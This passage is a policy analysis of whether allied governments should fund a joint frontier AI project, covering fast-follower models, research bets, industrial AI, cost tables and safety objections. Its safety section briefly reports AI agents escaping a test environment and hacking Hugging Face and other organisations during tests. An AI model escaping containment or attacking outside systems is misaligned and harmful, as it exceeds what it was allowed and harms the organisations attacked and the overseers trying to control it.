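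Suppose the coalition lost all American models for a year and refused to use Chinese ones. A follower that delivered four-fifths of the benefit of the best models would be worth about $215 billion in that year. It would justify its cost if the chance of such a year were more than about one in four. It would be worth much less if governments were willing to run Chinese models on their own machines.

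Open models also limit what an access deal needs to include. A government could ask for a copy of an American model to keep running during a cut-off, but after four to ten months that copy would probably be no better than the best open model.

### A different research bet

Some researchers think today's approach will not lead to the most capable or most trustworthy AI, and that a new one could make the American lead in computing power less important. The European Future AI Initiative is pursuing a new approach, with a first phase of more than €1 billion. LawZero, a non-profit that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, is developing safer AI that gives answers and predictions but does not act on its own. AMI Labs in Paris, the company of the former Meta scientist Yann LeCun, is working on models that learn how the physical world behaves. It reportedly raised about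 $1 billion in early 2026.

Leicht doubts that small laboratories would beat richer developers to a new method, but a rich company can overlook an idea that does not suit its business. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, yet OpenAI did more with it in the following years.

The European initiative's ideas would be hard to keep exclusive, though, because American developers could read about a breakthrough in its open publications and apply it with many times as many chips. The breakthrough would advance science and might make AI safer, but someone would still have to pay to build a large version.

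These bets are attractive mainly because they are cheap. The project costs more than 400 times as much as the European initiative's first phase. If the project had a one-in-four chance of reaching the frontier, a €1 billion laboratory would need only about a one-in-1,700 chance to offer the same value for money. This comparison overstates the case for small bets, because nobody could find 400 equally good laboratories to fund. But a government that chose access deals or a follower could easily afford several small bets as well.

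### Industrial AI and adoption

Brookings proposes that these countries concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals, ports and railways instead of trying to match American chatbots. American companies are less dominant in these areas, and Europe, Japan and South Korea have the machines, engineers and operating data. China is a much stronger competitor there. It installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and Brookings does not think the coalition could compete with it on price. The coalition would instead focus on critical systems whose operators would refuse a Chinese controller at any price.

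Brookings suggests that a few governments and companies start by funding a joint project around Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that is building models for robots. Others could join later. Noetra expects to have a general model around the 2028 financial year and one for robotics around 2030.

Brookings estimates that a credible effort of this kind would take "several hundred billion dollars over several years", because it includes compute, energy and chips as well as models. It says existing European and national schemes could supply only tens of billions. The difference is that governments would pay through procurement. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. If they committed 1 per cent of that to European, Japanese and South Korean AI systems, suppliers would have about €20 billion a year of guaranteed sales, mostly from money already in budgets.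 Trade rules limit how far governments can favour their own suppliers, although they allow exceptions for security.

Some of that spending would also make sense however frontier AI develops, since a hospital needs its software to work with its equipment whichever model it uses. RUSI's commentary proposes a smaller scheme along these lines, in which Britain and Canada would buy and test AI together, run military trials and exchange staff. The commentary does not estimate the scheme's cost.

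If better adoption raised the 1 per cent gain from AI by a tenth, the core coalition would earn an extra $27 billion a year. This figure is only an illustration. Governments could get this gain with American models, open models or their own.

Industrial AI would not remove the dependence that worries Leicht. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the United States could delay its supply of compute too. This option suits governments that worry more about foreign control of their infrastructure than about falling behind in general-purpose models.

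### Staying out on safety grounds

Some people would oppose the project even if it were free. They think competition makes developers spend less time on safety, and that another frontier developer would make this worse. It would also create another set of dangerous weights for spies to steal.

These worries became much more common in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked other organisations during tests. In September, the Anthropic safety executive Evan Hubinger said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill the human race by the end of the decade. Days later, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development.

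On 21 September the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint statement, which appears on the website of the President of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also want to explore an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring governments together when models cross capability thresholds. Canada, Australia, Germany and the Commission signed, and they account for most of the core coalition's money. Britain, France and Japan did not sign at the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

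The statement does not ask anyone to pause, so a government could sign it and still build a frontier model. But a coalition that raced to catch up would find it harder to persuade the Americans to slow down. If the Americans did slow down, catching up would cost less and be less urgent.

Britain, France, Japan, Canada and others signed the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. Developers promised to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training, and to support independent evaluation where the risk justifies it. A joint project could make the same promises, and several governments would check that it kept them.

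#### Would a public project be safer?

Abecassis and colleagues answer the safety objection by arguing that a public project could be safer than a private one, because several governments would oversee it and it would have public safeguards. Belfield similarly argues that people in a project with several governments have to share evidence and defend their decisions, which makes it less likely that one person takes a reckless risk.

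The effect on safety depends heavily on whether the project would replace other developers or join them. Belfield's partnership would bring frontier training together in one place, which is a large part of why he ranks it safest. Leicht's project would leave every American and Chinese developer in business and add one more. It would also be under pressure to move fast, since every six months of delay is supposed to cost $100 billion. It might still improve safety if its methods were better and others copied them, or if its researchers gave governments an independent view of what the newest models can do. Governments could get some of that independent view from testing bodies like Britain's AI Security Institute, at a tiny fraction of the price.

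Even a small effect on safety would matter as much as the project's price. If a disaster would cost the core coalition one year's GDP, raising or lowering its probability by one percentage point would change the expected loss by $269 billion. Nobody can measure the project's effect on safety that precisely, so a minister who gives safety a lot of weight has to judge mainly by how the project would be run.

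### Does money buy the frontier?

xAI is the best evidence that the project could work. Elon Musk started the company in 2023, and in July 2025, after it had raised roughly $20 billion, its model Grok 4 had the top score on several standard tests. A new developer with money, a determined founder and a very large data centre reached the frontier in little more than two years, which is the time Leicht allows, although xAI has not kept the lead.

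Of the five largest American data centre builders, only Alphabet, which owns Google, has regularly produced leading models of its own. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have not, though each had more money than the project would have. Meta spent about $72 billion on capital investment in 2025 and offered some researchers very high pay, yet Leicht describes its laboratory as troubled by infighting. Microsoft and Amazon have trained models too, but their customers mostly use those of OpenAI and Anthropic for the hardest work.

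Anthropic had one of the best models in the world in 2025, and its accounts imply that it spent about $12.7 billion that year (its revenue plus its operating loss). By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending $17.6 billion a quarter, a rate of about $70 billion a year. That increase supports Leicht's view that the frontier is quickly becoming more expensive. His $125 billion a year is still well above Anthropic's rate, partly because the project would buy its chips instead of renting them.

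China is the clearest example of a country doing well with less money. Brookings cites Stanford's estimate that private investors put $286 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI. The Chinese figure omits much state-directed money, so the real ratio is smaller than 23 to one. Still, the best Chinese models are only months behind. Evidently, cheap methods and good engineers can get a country close to the frontier, but closing the last few months of the gap is very expensive.

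No government has yet built a frontier model, so there is no good precedent for estimating the project's chance of success. Since 2023, four very well-funded companies (xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) have tried to join the leaders, and one briefly reached the top. One in four is therefore a reasonable starting estimate, though four cases are far too few to rely on. The project's owners would be more patient than those of the four companies, but there would be many more of them, and its suppliers would answer to a government that might want it to fail.

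### Weighing the options

The project is worth its full price only if the coalition loses American models for a long time, being at the frontier matters greatly, and the project succeeds. Multiplying the probabilities of these three conditions gives the chance that the project is both needed and successful. Dividing the $500 billion price by that chance gives the amount that success would have to be worth.

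All the probabilities in the table are illustrations, not forecasts. "Losing access" means for a year or more.

| Illustrative case | Losing access | Frontier matters greatly | Project succeeds | Needed and successful | What success must be worth | Option it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington mostly keeps selling | 10% | 50% | 25% | 1.3% | $40tn | Access deals |
| Access fails, but older models are good enough | 50% | 10% | 25% | 1.3% | $40tn | Fast follower and industrial AI |
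| Even odds on both of Leicht's premises | 50% | 50% | 25% | 6.3% | $8tn | Access deals, with a fast follower in reserve |
| Leicht's premises probably hold | 80% | 90% | 25% | 18% | $2.8tn | The project |
| The same, but Washington also blocks the chips | 80% | 90% | 5% | 3.6% | $14tn | Concessions to keep access, and research bets |

If going without a frontier model cost the core coalition 2 per cent of its GDP every year for ten years, it would lose about $5.4 trillion in total. The project would then be worth its price if the chance in the fifth column were above 9 per cent. If the project had a one-in-four chance of success, a minister would have to be about 60 per cent sure of each of Leicht's premises to justify the project. If she also thought it would add one percentage point to the risk of a disaster, she would have to be about 75 per cent sure of each.

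With even odds of success, the project falls just short of justifying its full cost. It would be worth funding if governments recovered half their money by selling shares or equipment, because success would then have to be worth only $4 trillion. A minister who valued military independence above any economic figure would approve it more readily.

The three probabilities also affect each other. If the frontier mattered greatly, Washington would be more likely to restrict access to it, which strengthens the case for the project. But a government that withheld its models would probably withhold chips too, which is why the last case in the table looks so much worse than the one above it.

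Ministers could improve two of these estimates at little cost before committing any large sum. They could ask Washington for a binding access agreement, and if it refused, they would learn a good deal about how reliable American supply would be. They could also approach the handful of people capable of leading the project, which Leicht would do first. If none of them would take the job, the chance of success would be close to zero however much governments spent.
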